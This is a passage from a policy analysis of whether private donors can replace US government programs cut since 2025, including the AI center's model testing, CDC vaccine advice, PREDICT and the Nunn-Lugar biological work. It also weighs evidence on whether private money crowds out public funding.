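Money alone is seldom what keeps philanthropy from taking over the functions in the right-hand column. The Gates Foundation could have covered Moderna's canceled vaccine contracts with less than a tenth of what it planned to spend in 2026. But Moderna would have had no large customer for the finished vaccine unless a government agreed to buy the doses.

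Private money can sometimes help with diplomatic work if governments do the diplomacy. In 2002 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $5 million to help remove weapons-grade uranium from a research reactor near Belgrade. The money was for a nuclear cleanup that the Yugoslav government wanted and US agencies lacked the authority to fund. Governments still had to negotiate the removal, guard the convoy and send the uranium to Russia. The rescue of the measles laboratories likewise depended on the WHO's existing ties with governments. A charity that tried to secure a collection of dangerous pathogens without a government partner would probably be denied access.

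### Could METR do the AI center's testing?

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests how well AI models can carry out long tasks on their own. Developers including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access to their models. Neither METR nor the government's AI center can compel companies, which reduces the disadvantage of being outside government. METR can pay more than the federal scale allows, which matters because leading AI companies offer many times a government salary, according to IFP. It can also publish its findings, which the center no longer does.

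METR could not take over all of the center's work. It specializes in what models can do autonomously, so a funder would need other groups to test for biological and chemical risks. Those groups would lack classified information about what foreign governments and terrorists are trying to do. Without it, a biologist can judge whether a model gives correct advice on growing a virus, but may not know which advice a particular terrorist group is missing.

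METR's independence also has limits. It doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it depends on them for access to unreleased models, and a company that dislikes a tester's findings can decline to invite the tester back. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text. METR said this was not true of its other reports.

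Some lawmakers are interested in outside testing. In June 2026 the House Science Committee added support for independent AI testing and evaluation to a bill on the AI workforce. Outside government, the Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduces policy fellows who will try to improve how the government evaluates advanced models for its own use.

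Private money could therefore replace much of the testing that the center used to do in public, though not its classified work. As long as the center's findings stay secret, a dollar for an outside tester will probably do more to inform Congress and the public than a dollar for the center. The center would still be the better choice for a donor who mainly wants to warn officials of a danger, if those officials are willing to listen.

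### Could a university replace the CDC's vaccine advice?

A pediatrician can act on reviews from the University of Minnesota's Vaccine Integrity Project the day they come out, but the project can't give them the legal force of a federal recommendation.

Most private insurers must cover a vaccine without charge if the CDC recommends it on the advice of its vaccine committee. The committee's votes also determine which vaccines the government buys for the Vaccines for Children program, which serves about half of American children, many of them on Medicaid or without insurance. Philanthropists can fund their own review of the evidence, but however good it is, they can't use it to order vaccines for that program.

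Institutions such as insurers and states can choose to give private advice some force. In September 2025 AHIP, the insurers' trade association, promised that its members would keep covering, until the end of 2026, every vaccine that was on the federal list at the start of that month. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue their own recommendations. Private guidance is most useful to bodies like these, which can act on it but may lack the staff to review hundreds of studies.

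The protection is uneven, though. A child whose parents have good insurance may keep getting a vaccine that the federal committee has dropped, while a child who depends on the federal program may not. The reviewers also rely on monitoring of vaccines after approval, and would have less evidence to review if the CDC systems that supply much of the safety data deteriorated. The project is still worth funding, but as a way to limit the damage until the federal process is reliable again.

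### Who gave donors the right?

The objection that donors overrule voters by reviving canceled programs is weak when the work takes place outside government. Voters elect a government partly to decide how to spend public money, and officials who stop funding a laboratory have decided that taxpayers shouldn't pay for it, not that nobody else may. In many of the 2025 cuts, elected officials also disagreed with each other. A donor who supports an outbreak project while the administration withholds money that Congress approved for it is siding with one elected branch against another.

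The objection is stronger when private money pays for work inside an agency. If Congress deliberately keeps an office small, a donor who staffs it with borrowed experts enlarges the government without a vote. GAO warned in 1980 that gifts weaken congressional oversight because they bypass the appropriations process, even though 41 agencies had received only $21.6 million in gifts the year before. A $16 million gift to the AI center would exceed the center's entire appropriation.

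Donors also choose which programs to save, and voters can't remove them if they choose badly. In 2025 they gave generously to programs with a good estimate of lives saved per dollar, while the measles laboratories struggled to raise a few million dollars. If a congressional committee had made these choices, health officials could have testified before it, though its choices might have been worse.

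Donors could also gain influence over offices that judge their industries. The Federation of American Scientists describes two cases from a 2019 Congressional Research Service report. The CDC Foundation accepted money from Coca-Cola for work on obesity and diet. The National Football League gave money for brain disease research through the foundation that supports the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and allegedly tried to influence which scientists got the grant. The NIH ended up paying for the disputed study itself, which it could afford because it had a large budget of its own. An office that relied on a donor for most of its money would find it much harder to refuse that donor.

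The AI center would be especially exposed to this problem. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic, whose models the center tests. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, a Washington Examiner investigation, Crozier (2026) reported that the company's allies were backing organizations that warn about the harms of AI. Funders with a financial stake can still be sincerely worried, and many people with no stake in any AI company share the concern. But if a donor with ties to Anthropic were paying the center's testers, a competitor that received a poor assessment could easily dismiss it as biased.

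Such a gift would also be politically dangerous for the center. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism, the philanthropic movement associated with many AI safety funders, for promoting AI "doom". Critics of the administration call these attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI. Even if the critics are right, a donation from these funders could give officials a reason to distrust the center's findings or dismiss its staff.

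The fiercest argument so far has been over privately funded staff rather than gifts. In October 2023 Politico reported that Coefficient Giving was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics said the fellows steered lawmakers toward speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. Some also feared that the policies these funders favored, such as licenses for advanced models, would protect the leading companies from competition. Horizon denied promoting a particular policy agenda.

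Privately funded fellows have worked in Congress since at least 1973, when the American Association for the Advancement of Science began placing scientists there. Congressional offices often lack their own technical staff. The AI fellows were more controversial because so much of their funding came from one funder with strong views on the laws Congress was considering. The job also matters, because a fellow who measures whether a model can write malware has less room to favor a donor than one who drafts a licensing bill, and other testers can check the measurement.

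IFP argues that an agency foundation would make such fellowships more accountable, because Congress would define the foundation's mission and the agency would help choose the projects. That would be better than a private program that answers only to its funders. Disclosing who paid for a test would also help, since readers could examine the result more carefully, but it wouldn't make the office less dependent on the donor.

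Having several funders reduces that dependence, because an office or a nonprofit can keep operating if it loses one of them. AI has enough potential donors to make this realistic. By 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists, some of the largest philanthropies and individual donors had given about $1.5 billion to AI work, and ten foundations had promised another $200 million to reduce AI's harms and promote responsible use. The funders who care most about catastrophic risks are a smaller group who tend to know one another and share assumptions. A tester funded by three of them is less independent than one with three unconnected donors, so it should also look for support from people who don't share their views on AI.

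The best argument for private funding is that outsiders can keep publishing when an agency stops. The vaccine reviewers in Minnesota can contradict the health secretary without losing their jobs, and METR can report on a model that the White House has praised. A foundation that paid for METR's experts to work inside the AI center would give up that advantage, because the administration would decide whether anyone else saw their findings.

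## What is lost when a program lapses?

When the government cut outbreak and threat reduction programs before 2025, the money usually came back within a year or two, and sometimes Congress restored it before anything closed. The main exception was Russia, where the two governments stopped cooperating and more money would not have helped. The cuts since 2025 went deeper, and most of the evidence of harm from them is still expert opinion and projections.

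Suppose the hypothetical fever network, with its 40 clinics and eight laboratory scientists, closes for a year and then gets its grant back. It has missed a year of blood tests, so any outbreak that began that year had more time to spread. It must also pay to hire and train people, sign new agreements with clinics and replace equipment. If someone switched off the freezers, money can't replace the 30,000 samples or the chance to trace a newly discovered virus back through them. A scientist who has moved to a drug company may not return, and a health ministry that lost its American partner overnight may be slower to share results next time.

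How much is lost also depends on whether a program's results last after it ends. A missile that an American program dismantled in the 1990s stays dismantled after the program closes, but a surveillance network has to keep running to detect anything.

### The end of threat reduction in Russia

The Cooperative Threat Reduction program is better known as Nunn-Lugar, after the two senators who proposed it. A failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 raised fears that the Soviet Union would lose control of its nuclear weapons. That November, Congress allowed the Defense Department to spend up to $400 million to help secure and destroy them. In *Budget Would Slash Nunn-Lugar Program*, Reif (2020) credits the program with helping to deactivate thousands of Soviet warheads and missiles and destroy thousands of tons of chemical weapons agents.

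The Pentagon began its biological work in Russia in 1996. The Soviet Union had run the largest biological weapons program in history, and American officials worried that its scientists might sell their knowledge. The Pentagon paid for better security at former weapons laboratories and for joint research that gave the scientists civilian careers. It worked with about 400 of them and spent more than $100 million, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Biological Threat Reduction Engagement with the Russian Federation, 1996-2013* (2022).

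The work ended in stages. In 2010 Russia's president signed a decree withdrawing from the international center that gave the projects their legal basis. The Pentagon's main agreement with Russia expired in June 2013, and Russia invaded Crimea the next year. Congress then barred spending on military cooperation with Russia. Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015) reports that in December 2014 Russian officials said their state nuclear company would no longer accept American help with security upgrades. A private gift could not have kept the work going, because Russia no longer wanted the work done.

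Much of what the program had achieved survived the lapse. By 2013 it had finished most of its work on retired missiles and warhead storage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. The US probably lost more in biology, where the program's work depended on continuing contact with scientists. *Ceding American Biodefense Is a Gift to Russia* (Regan 2025) cites reports from October 2024 that Russia was expanding military laboratories where Soviet researchers had studied viruses such as Ebola for use as weapons. It is hard to say how much the lapse contributed to that, because the joint projects may never have reached those laboratories and Russia might have expanded them anyway.

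### Two cuts that Congress prevented

After the work in Russia ended, the Pentagon's biological program kept growing elsewhere. It eventually helped about 30 countries detect outbreaks and handle pathogens safely, and by fiscal 2016 it made up nearly 60 percent of the Pentagon's budget request for threat reduction.

The first Trump administration proposed cutting the biological program from $203 million to $127 million for fiscal 2021. Defense Secretary Mark Esper wanted to free up money for new weapons, and told Congress in January 2020 that the cut fell on "low-to-near zero probability threats". That month, a Thai laboratory supported by the program detected the first coronavirus case outside China.

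The early detection was good evidence that the laboratory worked and made the cut hard to defend, but it is weak evidence that the program was worth its cost, because it did not prevent the pandemic. In Roll Call's *Hill recoils at proposed cut to Pentagon anti-pandemic effort* (2020), a Republican aide on the Senate Armed Services Committee said that cutting so much "at this time" would be unwise. Congress provided $225 million. The Biden administration then proposed almost the same cut, to $124 million, and Congress provided $229 million, according to Roll Call's *Congress rejects Biden’s proposed cut to biosafety program* (2022). AviationPros' *Congress Trims Funding for Pentagon ‘Chem-Bio’ Programs* reported that Congress again provided more than the president had requested in fiscal 2023.

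That protection has since weakened. Congress gave Cooperative Threat Reduction as a whole $360 million in fiscal 2021, according to Arms Control Today's *Biden Budget Cuts Threat Reduction Efforts*. In March 2025 the Pentagon told the agencies that counter biological and chemical threats to plan for anything from a 25 percent cut to closure, Regan writes. The program survived, but it received $282.8 million for fiscal 2026, about a fifth less than in 2021 even before adjusting for inflation. The administration has requested $221.3 million for 2027, according to the Department of War's *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book*.

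The CDC faced a similar threat of cuts in 2018. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Congress had given it nearly $600 million over five years to help other countries prevent outbreaks. That January, with the money running out, the CDC planned to concentrate on ten priority countries and wind down its programs in 39 others. It did not make those cuts, though Senator Chuck Schumer was still saying two years later that it had.

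Donors never had to replace the CDC's emergency money for global anti-pandemic work, because Congress raised the agency's regular funding for it. That funding rose from $58 million in fiscal 2017 to about $108 million in 2018 and $183 million in 2020, according to FactCheck.org's *False Claim About CDC's Global Anti-Pandemic Work* (2020). Donors also had no reason to act quickly, since the emergency money was due to last until September 2019.

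A threatened cut can do some damage even if it never happens. Claire Standley, a global health researcher at Georgetown University, said in McCarthy (2020), *Joy Behar wrongly says Trump shut down 37 global anti-pandemic programs*, that inconsistent funding had made it difficult for the CDC to sustain what it had built. This is plausible because good epidemiologists may leave rather than wait 18 months to learn whether their jobs still exist, but nobody seems to have counted how many left.

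### PREDICT and the pandemic

USAID started PREDICT in 2009 to find animal viruses that might infect people. The program cost about $200 million over ten years. Its teams sampled more than 10,000 bats and 2,000 other mammals and found about 1,200 viruses with pandemic potential, including more than 160 new coronaviruses. PREDICT also trained and supported staff in 60 foreign laboratories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration ended pandemic early-warning program to detect coronaviruses* (2020).

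Field work stopped in September 2019, when PREDICT's second five-year term ended, and its partner organizations laid off dozens of scientists and analysts. USAID gave them until March 2020 to finish their reports, with no new money. It was planning a successor but had apparently arranged nothing for the months in between. Senator Angus King warned USAID about the gap in November. On December 31, the day China reported the first covid cases to the WHO, USAID replied that PREDICT would still close in March.

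In January 2020, PREDICT's remaining staff began helping laboratories in several countries test for the new virus. They paid for this with money left over from the previous year, according to CNN's *Trump administration shuttered pandemic monitoring program, then scrambled to extend it* (2020). That money in effect served as a bridge grant. USAID provided another $2.26 million on April 1, six months after the field work had stopped.

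PREDICT's extension saved its emergency work but not its original mission. Peter Daszak, whose organization was one of the program's main partners, wanted to examine hundreds of stored wildlife samples to identify animals that might have passed the covid virus to people. The University of California, Davis, which led PREDICT, announced that the extension would cover such research, but program leaders expected most of the money to go to the immediate outbreak. The samples had survived the lapse, but there was little money to study them.

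If PREDICT had continued, another few months of field work would probably not have found the covid virus, which it had failed to find in ten years of looking. Keeping the laid-off staff might have helped more, because they knew the laboratories that suddenly needed tests and supplies. Some of what PREDICT had built outlasted its funding, because people keep their training when a grant ends. Jonna Mazet, its former director, said that scientists it had trained in Rwanda prompted early social distancing there, though she was naturally inclined to credit the program.

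Public money for preventing spillover, the jump of a virus from animals to people, took longer to return. USAID planned to launch a $100 million successor to PREDICT, STOP Spillover, in October 2020, according to International Business Times' *US Virus-Hunting Project Back On Track After Untimely Expiration In 2019*. PREDICT's field work had ended a year earlier. Private donors did not visibly help fill the gap, although the 2025 appeal for the measles laboratories raised about as much as the emergency extension cost.

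### When a foundation leaves

In nuclear security, a private funder withdrew. The MacArthur Foundation had supported research and advocacy on nuclear risks since the 1980s and supplied about half of the philanthropic money in the field. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field after a last round of grants worth about $30 million over three years.

MacArthur's board set a goal in 2015 of ending production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminating the stockpiles by 2025. *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, from the Arms Control Association, itself a grantee, reports that the board concluded there was "no longer a line of sight" to that goal. The board did not claim that the grantees had failed.

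The MacArthur Foundation withdrew its nuclear funding far more carefully than the government made its cuts in 2025. It gave ten of the field's anchor organizations $12.8 million in flexible support while they looked for other funders. Its evaluators interviewed 68 people, including grantees, nuclear experts and other funders, between December 2022 and July 2024. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reports that nearly half of the ten organizations had secured some replacement money, but most were worried about keeping up their work.

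A few grantees also said that women and people of color who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. This evidence is limited, but it suggests that a funding gap can drive out a field's newest people before its established ones. The interviews ended just as MacArthur's program did, so they could not show which organizations later shrank or closed.

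Other donors have filled part of the gap. Toma (2022) put the gap at about $5 million a year after counting new funders such as Longview Philanthropy. In April 2025, Longview, the Carnegie Corporation, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens launched a consortium with $10.2 million to distribute over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025).

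That averages almost exactly $5 million a year, but it does not mean the gap has closed. Carnegie had funded nuclear security for years and Toma had already counted Longview, so some of the consortium's money was not new. MacArthur had averaged roughly $17 million a year between 2015 and 2020.

The consortium chose its first 12 projects in January 2026 from nearly 500 applications, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Twelve organizations receive $5.4 million in grants* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports more than $68 million in promising proposals, so the $5.4 million in grants covered about 8 percent of what the consortium thought worth considering. That share is low for a field that has just lost its largest donor, even though any new fund attracts more good ideas than it can support.

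MacArthur's exit is a useful benchmark for the 2025 cuts. With three years' notice and money for the transition, about half of the strongest organizations in the field found some replacement funding. Groups that received stop-work orders in January 2025 had neither, and many were competing for the same donors.

### How the earlier cases compare

| Case | What lapsed | Did the money return? | Role of private money |
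|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threat reduction in Russia | Joint research and security upgrades, by 2014 | No; the Pentagon funded no more work there after fiscal 2014 | None possible without Russia's consent |
| Biological threat reduction worldwide, fiscal 2021 | Nothing; Congress rejected the cut | Congress provided more than the year before | None visible |
| CDC outbreak prevention abroad, 2018 | Nothing on the scale planned | Congress raised regular funding before the emergency money ran out | None visible |
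| PREDICT | Field work, and dozens of jobs | $2.26 million after six months; USAID planned a successor after a year | None visible |
| MacArthur's nuclear grants | The largest private source of funding in the field | Partly; a new consortium made its first grants in January 2026 | Other foundations filled part of the gap |

These cases can't show how much harm a typical lapse does, because nobody can observe the same program both with and without its funding. They are also unrepresentative, because programs with well-placed defenders tend to attract press coverage and get their money back, while a small project can close without leaving any public record. Covid changed the politics too. Without it, Congress might have accepted the Pentagon's cut, and USAID might have taken longer to find emergency money for PREDICT.

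The most important difference from 2025 is that the agencies survived the earlier cuts. When PREDICT's extension came through, USAID still had officials who knew the partner organizations and could sign the paperwork. In 2025 USAID lost most of its outbreak team before the State Department took over its remaining programs, so work may now take longer to resume after funding is restored.

### Detecting and fighting outbreaks since 2025

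The May 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo has been the main test of the weakened system. *Did Trump's policies open the path for Ebola outbreak?* (Mathis, 2026) cites experts who said the aid cuts had made the virus harder to detect. They may well be right, since the freeze had interrupted basic work such as moving samples to laboratories. But they made these judgments within weeks of the outbreak and did not measure how many days the cuts had delayed detection.

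KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026) found that US money had arrived at least as fast as in earlier outbreaks. It also noted that the government had reorganized its response and changed how it worked with international partners, and described the consequences of the reorganization as unknown.

By November the outbreak was still not under control. *Trump Gutted USAID. Congo Pays the Price in an Ebola Epidemic* (Gambino and Nabunya, 2026) blames the cuts, but also lists the lack of an effective vaccine, a weak health system and armed conflict. All three would have hampered the response even if USAID had survived.

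Between 2018 and 2023, countries with US health security partnerships improved in 9 of 15 technical areas, and their average outbreak response times fell, according to KFF. This is a before-and-after comparison, and some of these countries might have improved anyway, especially during a pandemic that forced governments everywhere to build laboratories. If the partnerships did cause much of the improvement, the countries could lose some of it over several years as equipment breaks and trained staff leave. A study done in 2026 would show only the beginning of that decline.

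### Interrupted research

*Innovation Interrupted*, by the Global Health Technologies Coalition, an advocacy group, maps research that the 2025 changes disrupted. It includes projects in dozens of American cities and abroad that were funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), USAID and BARDA. Because the group chose which projects to include, the map is good evidence that the disruption was widespread but can't show what share of research stopped. The NIH alone canceled $577 million for developing drugs against the covid virus and six other types of virus with pandemic potential, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Call to Action for Global Health Security* (2025).

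Interrupted research can be inexpensive to resume, but sometimes it can't be resumed at all. A chemist can return to a frozen compound a year later and lose little except time. A clinical trial is harder to resume because patients who stop taking a drug halfway through usually can't just start again. If the researchers have to recruit new patients, much of the original spending is wasted.

When a program lapses, data can also be lost, sometimes permanently. After the administration stopped more than two dozen household health surveys in 2025, some of that year's information could still be recovered, because interviewers can later ask mothers about births and deaths in previous years. An outbreak laboratory has no similar way to recover missing data, because it can't test blood that nobody collected.

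### Departed staff and lost trust

Much more is known about how many people the government dismissed than about where they went. Some have continued similar work, including the teams behind PRO and the DIV Fund. But the DIV Fund's team already knew its donors, an advantage that a laboratory adviser in Kinshasa probably lacked.

Staff who move to a new employer also can't take everything with them. An epidemiologist who leaves the CDC for a university keeps their expertise but loses the post that brought them into regular contact with a foreign health ministry. A tester who leaves the AI center for a company or nonprofit would likewise lose access to classified findings.

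Trust between governments is the hardest loss to measure. After the US ended its USAID partnerships in Africa during an earlier Ebola outbreak, Russia sent officials to Uganda to help, according to Regan. Russia has long accused American-funded laboratories in countries such as Ukraine of making biological weapons, a claim that the US government and a senior UN official have denied.

In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing director of national intelligence, released US intelligence about some of these laboratories. It included an old warning that one in Ukraine probably held dangerous pathogens and was vulnerable to Russian attack. RFE/RL reported that it was unclear whether any of the information was new. A government that hosts one of these laboratories already has to defend it against Russian accusations, and such publicity makes that more awkward. It may hesitate to host another, even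 if Congress restores all the funding.

### Modeled and observed deaths

The largest estimates of harm from the cuts are projections. NTI's list, for example, includes experts' warning that South Africa could see up to 500,000 additional deaths over ten years after the US stopped funding the UN's HIV program. That figure depends on how long the cut lasts and whether anyone else pays for treatment. NTI published its list in April 2025, before Congress had decided what to fund for 2026, and did not explain how the experts reached their figure.

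The Rapid Response Fund's estimate of lives saved is also modeled, not observed. It is the number of services the fund paid for multiplied by the expected benefit of each.

Counts of observed deaths would be more convincing, but they are hard to collect in the countries that lost the most aid. Many deaths there are never officially registered, and the household surveys that fill the gap were also cut. Even a reliable count would not show which deaths the cuts caused. A low count is therefore poor evidence that the cuts did little harm.

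Neither type of estimate includes much of the biosecurity loss, because the value of surveillance depends mostly on pandemics that may not begin for years.

### When a lapse does less harm

Some lapsed programs, possibly including virus hunting, should not return in their old form. In October 2021 USAID launched DEEP VZN, a $125 million program to look for unknown viruses in wildlife, as PREDICT had done. Two White House biosecurity officials, Jason Matheny and Daniel Gastfriend, privately advised USAID's head to shut it down. Critics feared that the program could start a pandemic if a researcher caught a virus in the field or if one escaped from a laboratory.

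USAID ended DEEP VZN in 2023, citing "the relative risks and impact of our programming", according to the BMJ Group. Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled* reported that USAID had allocated only about 10 percent of the promised money and that field work had not begun. Stopping that early wasted little, but USAID would have lost much more if it had first hired teams and built laboratories in all 12 pilot countries.

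The Pentagon also had a reasonable complaint about its biological program in 2020. An official said it had turned into "partnership building" far beyond its original mission. By then the program mainly helped other countries find outbreaks, which is valuable work but arguably belonged in a health agency's budget. If another agency had taken over the laboratories, the Pentagon could have left without much harm. The administration proposed no such transfer, so the cut would have removed the money without replacing it.

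Asha George, who directs the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, says almost every administration dismantles its predecessor's biodefense plans. On a One Health Trust podcast, she described the 2025 cuts as careless. She did not expect the old system to return, but thought the next one could be more efficient. She wants experts to record now what the country is losing and how much each part was worth, because otherwise a future Congress would spend years working that out before it could rebuild.

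Such a record would cost a funder very little and would help distinguish the programs worth restoring from those worth redesigning. PREDICT included both kinds of work. A donor who had rescued all of it in 2019 would have saved the laboratory support that several countries needed within months, but would also have kept paying for the wildlife collection that USAID later abandoned as too risky.

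## Does private replacement money lead governments to cut more?

Private money probably displaces public money in some settings, but few of them resemble the 2025 cuts. Several researchers have found that governments spend less of their own money when donors pay into public budgets. The evidence of displacement is much weaker when donors fund nonprofits directly, as most emergency funders did in 2025.

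### How displacement would work

Suppose a foundation takes over the hypothetical fever network after its federal grant ends. The clinics stay open, so the two health ministries have no reason to protest and reporters have no closures to cover. The nonprofit that manages the project spends the summer writing reports for its new funder, when it might otherwise have been visiting congressional offices. The following spring, appropriations staff must divide a fixed total among many programs, and one that somebody else is paying for looks like a sensible place to save money.

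None of these people has to be hostile to the network. Even a budget official who wanted to prevent as many outbreaks as possible might send the next dollar to a laboratory that was about to close rather than to one with a private sponsor. Displacement is therefore hard to prevent just by having supporters in government.

Over time, if officials learn that foundations usually step in, they may also count on it when they choose the next cut, and the harm then falls on programs the first donor never supported. This moral hazard worried Dean Karlan, but it is very hard to measure. Most researchers compare the outside money entering a program or sector with the public money leaving the same one.

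### What a private dollar adds

Let r be the number of public dollars that officials withdraw, or fail to restore, for each private dollar. Each private dollar then adds 1 − r dollars to the program, and a donor who wants to add one dollar must give 1/(1 − r) dollars.

Suppose the foundation gives the fever network $5 million for a year.

- If r = 0, officials do exactly what they would have done anyway, and the network gains the full $5 million.
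- If r = 0.5, officials hold back $2.5 million that they would otherwise have restored. The network gains $2.5 million, and each added dollar has cost the foundation two.
- If r = 1, officials hold back the whole $5 million. The network has no more than it would have had without the gift, and the foundation has in effect made a donation to the Treasury.

The value of r can also fall outside this range. If r is above 1, the gift leaves the network with less money than before. If r is negative, the gift attracts public money, perhaps because officials would rather fund a working network than rebuild a closed one.

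In practice, a private grant changes the odds that the government restores funding. Say the agency has a 40 percent chance of reinstating the $5 million grant for a year, and a $2.5 million bridge grant would lower that to 30 percent. The expected loss is 10 percent of $5 million, or $500,000, and dividing that by the size of the bridge grant gives an r of 0.2. If the reinstated grant would last four years, the expected loss is $2 million and r is 0.8. A small bridge grant can therefore lose a lot of federal funding if it makes a long restoration even slightly less likely. If the bridge grant instead raised the chance of a four-year restoration to 50 percent by keeping the laboratory open, r would be −0.8.

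The formula does not account for when money arrives or what officials do with the money they save. A private dollar that pays a scientist in March may be worth more than a federal dollar in September, if the scientist would have left by June. Batniji and Bendavid (2013), in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, point out that diverting health money to a water chlorination plant is a much smaller loss than diverting it to new cars for the cabinet. If Congress moved the fever network's $5 million to another outbreak program, the foundation would have failed to enlarge the network but might still have helped prevent outbreaks.

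### Gifts to colleges and charities

Much of the research on public and private funding is about whether government grants discourage private giving. A smaller group of economists has studied whether private giving discourages government funding, under the name "government free riding", as in Becker and Lindsay's *Does the Government Free Ride?* (1994).

Public colleges receive both state money and private gifts, so they can show whether one displaces the other. Sav (2012), in *Government Free Riding in the Public Provision of Higher Education*, followed more than 1,000 of them and estimated that each dollar of private giving displaced 83 cents of state funding. The figure was 71 cents at research universities that grant doctorates, 87 cents at colleges whose highest degree is a master's, and $1.10 at two-year colleges. Sav compares the 83 cents with estimates of 45 cents for the 1960s and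 $1.07 for the 1980s.

These estimates are not stable. An earlier study, *Private Giving Crowding Government Funding in Public Higher Education*, estimated overall displacement at only 43 percent and found that state money rose with gifts at master's-level and two-year colleges, the same groups for which Sav later estimated the most displacement. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a college that loses state money has a strong reason to ask its graduates for more gifts. That would produce the same pattern even if legislators ignored gifts.

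In *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, however, Heutel (2014) found no evidence that private donations to independent charities affected their government grants. He used a large set of nonprofits' tax returns to test whether donations led to smaller grants or attracted grants by acting as a sign of quality. The two effects might have canceled out, or the data might have missed a modest one, but the result is encouraging for a funder thinking of supporting a nonprofit that has lost a federal contract.

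One plausible reason for the difference is that a public college belongs to the government that funds it. Legislators see its accounts, know roughly what it needs, and can adjust their funding accordingly. An independent nonprofit may have dozens of funders, and the official who handles one of its grants may know little about its other funding.

### Health aid to poorer countries

The largest body of evidence concerns foreign aid for health. That aid comes mainly from other governments, so the evidence applies less directly to philanthropy, but the budget decision is similar. When outside money arrives for health, a finance ministry decides whether to keep spending as much of its own.

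Lu, Schneider and colleagues (2010), in *Public financing of health in developing countries*, studied data on 111 countries from 1995 to 2006. They calculated what each government spent on health from its own funds by subtracting the aid it received from its reported health spending. After controlling for national income, the size of government, debt relief and HIV, they found that each dollar of aid to a government was associated with a fall of 43 to 46 cents in its own health spending. When they corrected for effects that build up over several years, the estimates rose to between $1.01 and $1.14.

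At the lowest of these figures, a donor would have to give about $1.75 to raise a country's health spending by $1, and at the highest, no donation would raise it.

Aid to nonprofits and other private organizations had the opposite association. For each dollar of it, governments spent between 58 cents and $1.72 more of their own money. Lu and colleagues had no explanation for how this would happen. An increase of $1.72 per dollar of aid is hard to believe, which is a reason to distrust the exact estimates of both increases and decreases in spending.

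The data were also poor. The World Health Organization and the International Monetary Fund both track government health spending, but the correlation between their figures was only 0.65, and more than a third of the WHO figures were missing and had to be estimated statistically. When records did not identify who had received the aid, Lu and colleagues assumed it was the government. If some of that money had gone to charities, subtracting it from government health spending would have understated what governments spent themselves, especially where aid was highest. They tested this assumption and found consistent results.

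In the Center for Global Development's *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (2012), the economist David Roodman accepted that the correlation might be real but argued that the study had not shown what caused it. Governments that spend little on health may attract more aid because they spend little. Lu and colleagues had tried to address this by using earlier values of the data as stand-ins, called instruments, which are supposed to be free of such reverse effects. With too many instruments, the usual test for bad ones stops working. When Roodman used fewer, the instruments began to fail the test.

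He also argued that if governments withdrew a dollar for every dollar of health aid, PEPFAR, the US program against HIV, would have put no additional people on treatment, which is not credible.

Two Stanford researchers, Batniji and Bendavid, also challenged the result, arguing that a few unusual countries had driven it. They then discovered that they had reported the wrong statistical model, and in *Retraction* (2012) they acknowledged that the corrected analysis gave an effect of similar size to the original. A further critique was that the data might not capture aid that passed through government budgets. Dieleman, Graves and Hanlon responded in *The fungibility of health aid* by adding 23 countries and four years of data, and still found significant displacement.

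The newest estimate, from *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* (Federspiel and Borghi, 2026), is smaller. The study covered 105 countries from 2005 to 2019, counted Gates Foundation grants along with official aid, and limited the number of instruments. A 1 percent increase in health aid through the public sector was associated with a 0.026 percent fall in the government's own health spending the next year. Because governments spend much more of their own money on health than they receive in aid, this is a fall of about 16 cents per dollar of aid at the sample's averages. Allowing for effects that build up over several years, as Lu and colleagues did, would raise it to roughly 50 cents.

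Federspiel and Borghi found no displacement when aid went to charities or companies. Their explanation is that "a government can only respond to what it can see." They did find displacement when aid went through governments, but the effect disappeared when they measured spending per person instead of as a share of the economy.

Countries also varied widely around these averages. Batniji and Bendavid found that some countries in the original data had reduced their own health spending as aid rose, while others had kept it steady or raised it. They suggest that governments may be more likely to cut their own spending when aid is earmarked for work they already fund than when it extends a program. They did not test this idea, but if they are right, the risk is higher for a backfill, because it pays for work the government used to fund.

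### From ordinary budgets to a political cut

| Evidence | Outside money | Estimated r | Main difference from a 2025 backfill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sav | Gifts to US public colleges | 0.83 | The colleges belong to the governments that fund them |
| Heutel | Donations to US nonprofits | No effect found | Covers nonprofits in general, not programs that officials had chosen to end |
| Lu and colleagues | Health aid to governments | 0.43 to 1.14 | Aid was rising, and most of it came from other governments |
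| Lu and colleagues | Health aid outside governments | −0.58 to −1.72 | Nobody knows how the effect would work |
| Federspiel and Borghi | Health aid to governments, including Gates grants | About 0.16 in the first year | Same as for the other aid studies |

These researchers mostly studied governments that received outside money and then adjusted their budgets. In 2025, the US government made its cuts before donors stepped in. A funder therefore needs to know whether private money stops a government from restoring what it has already cut, which is a different question from whether a gift leads a government to trim next year's budget.

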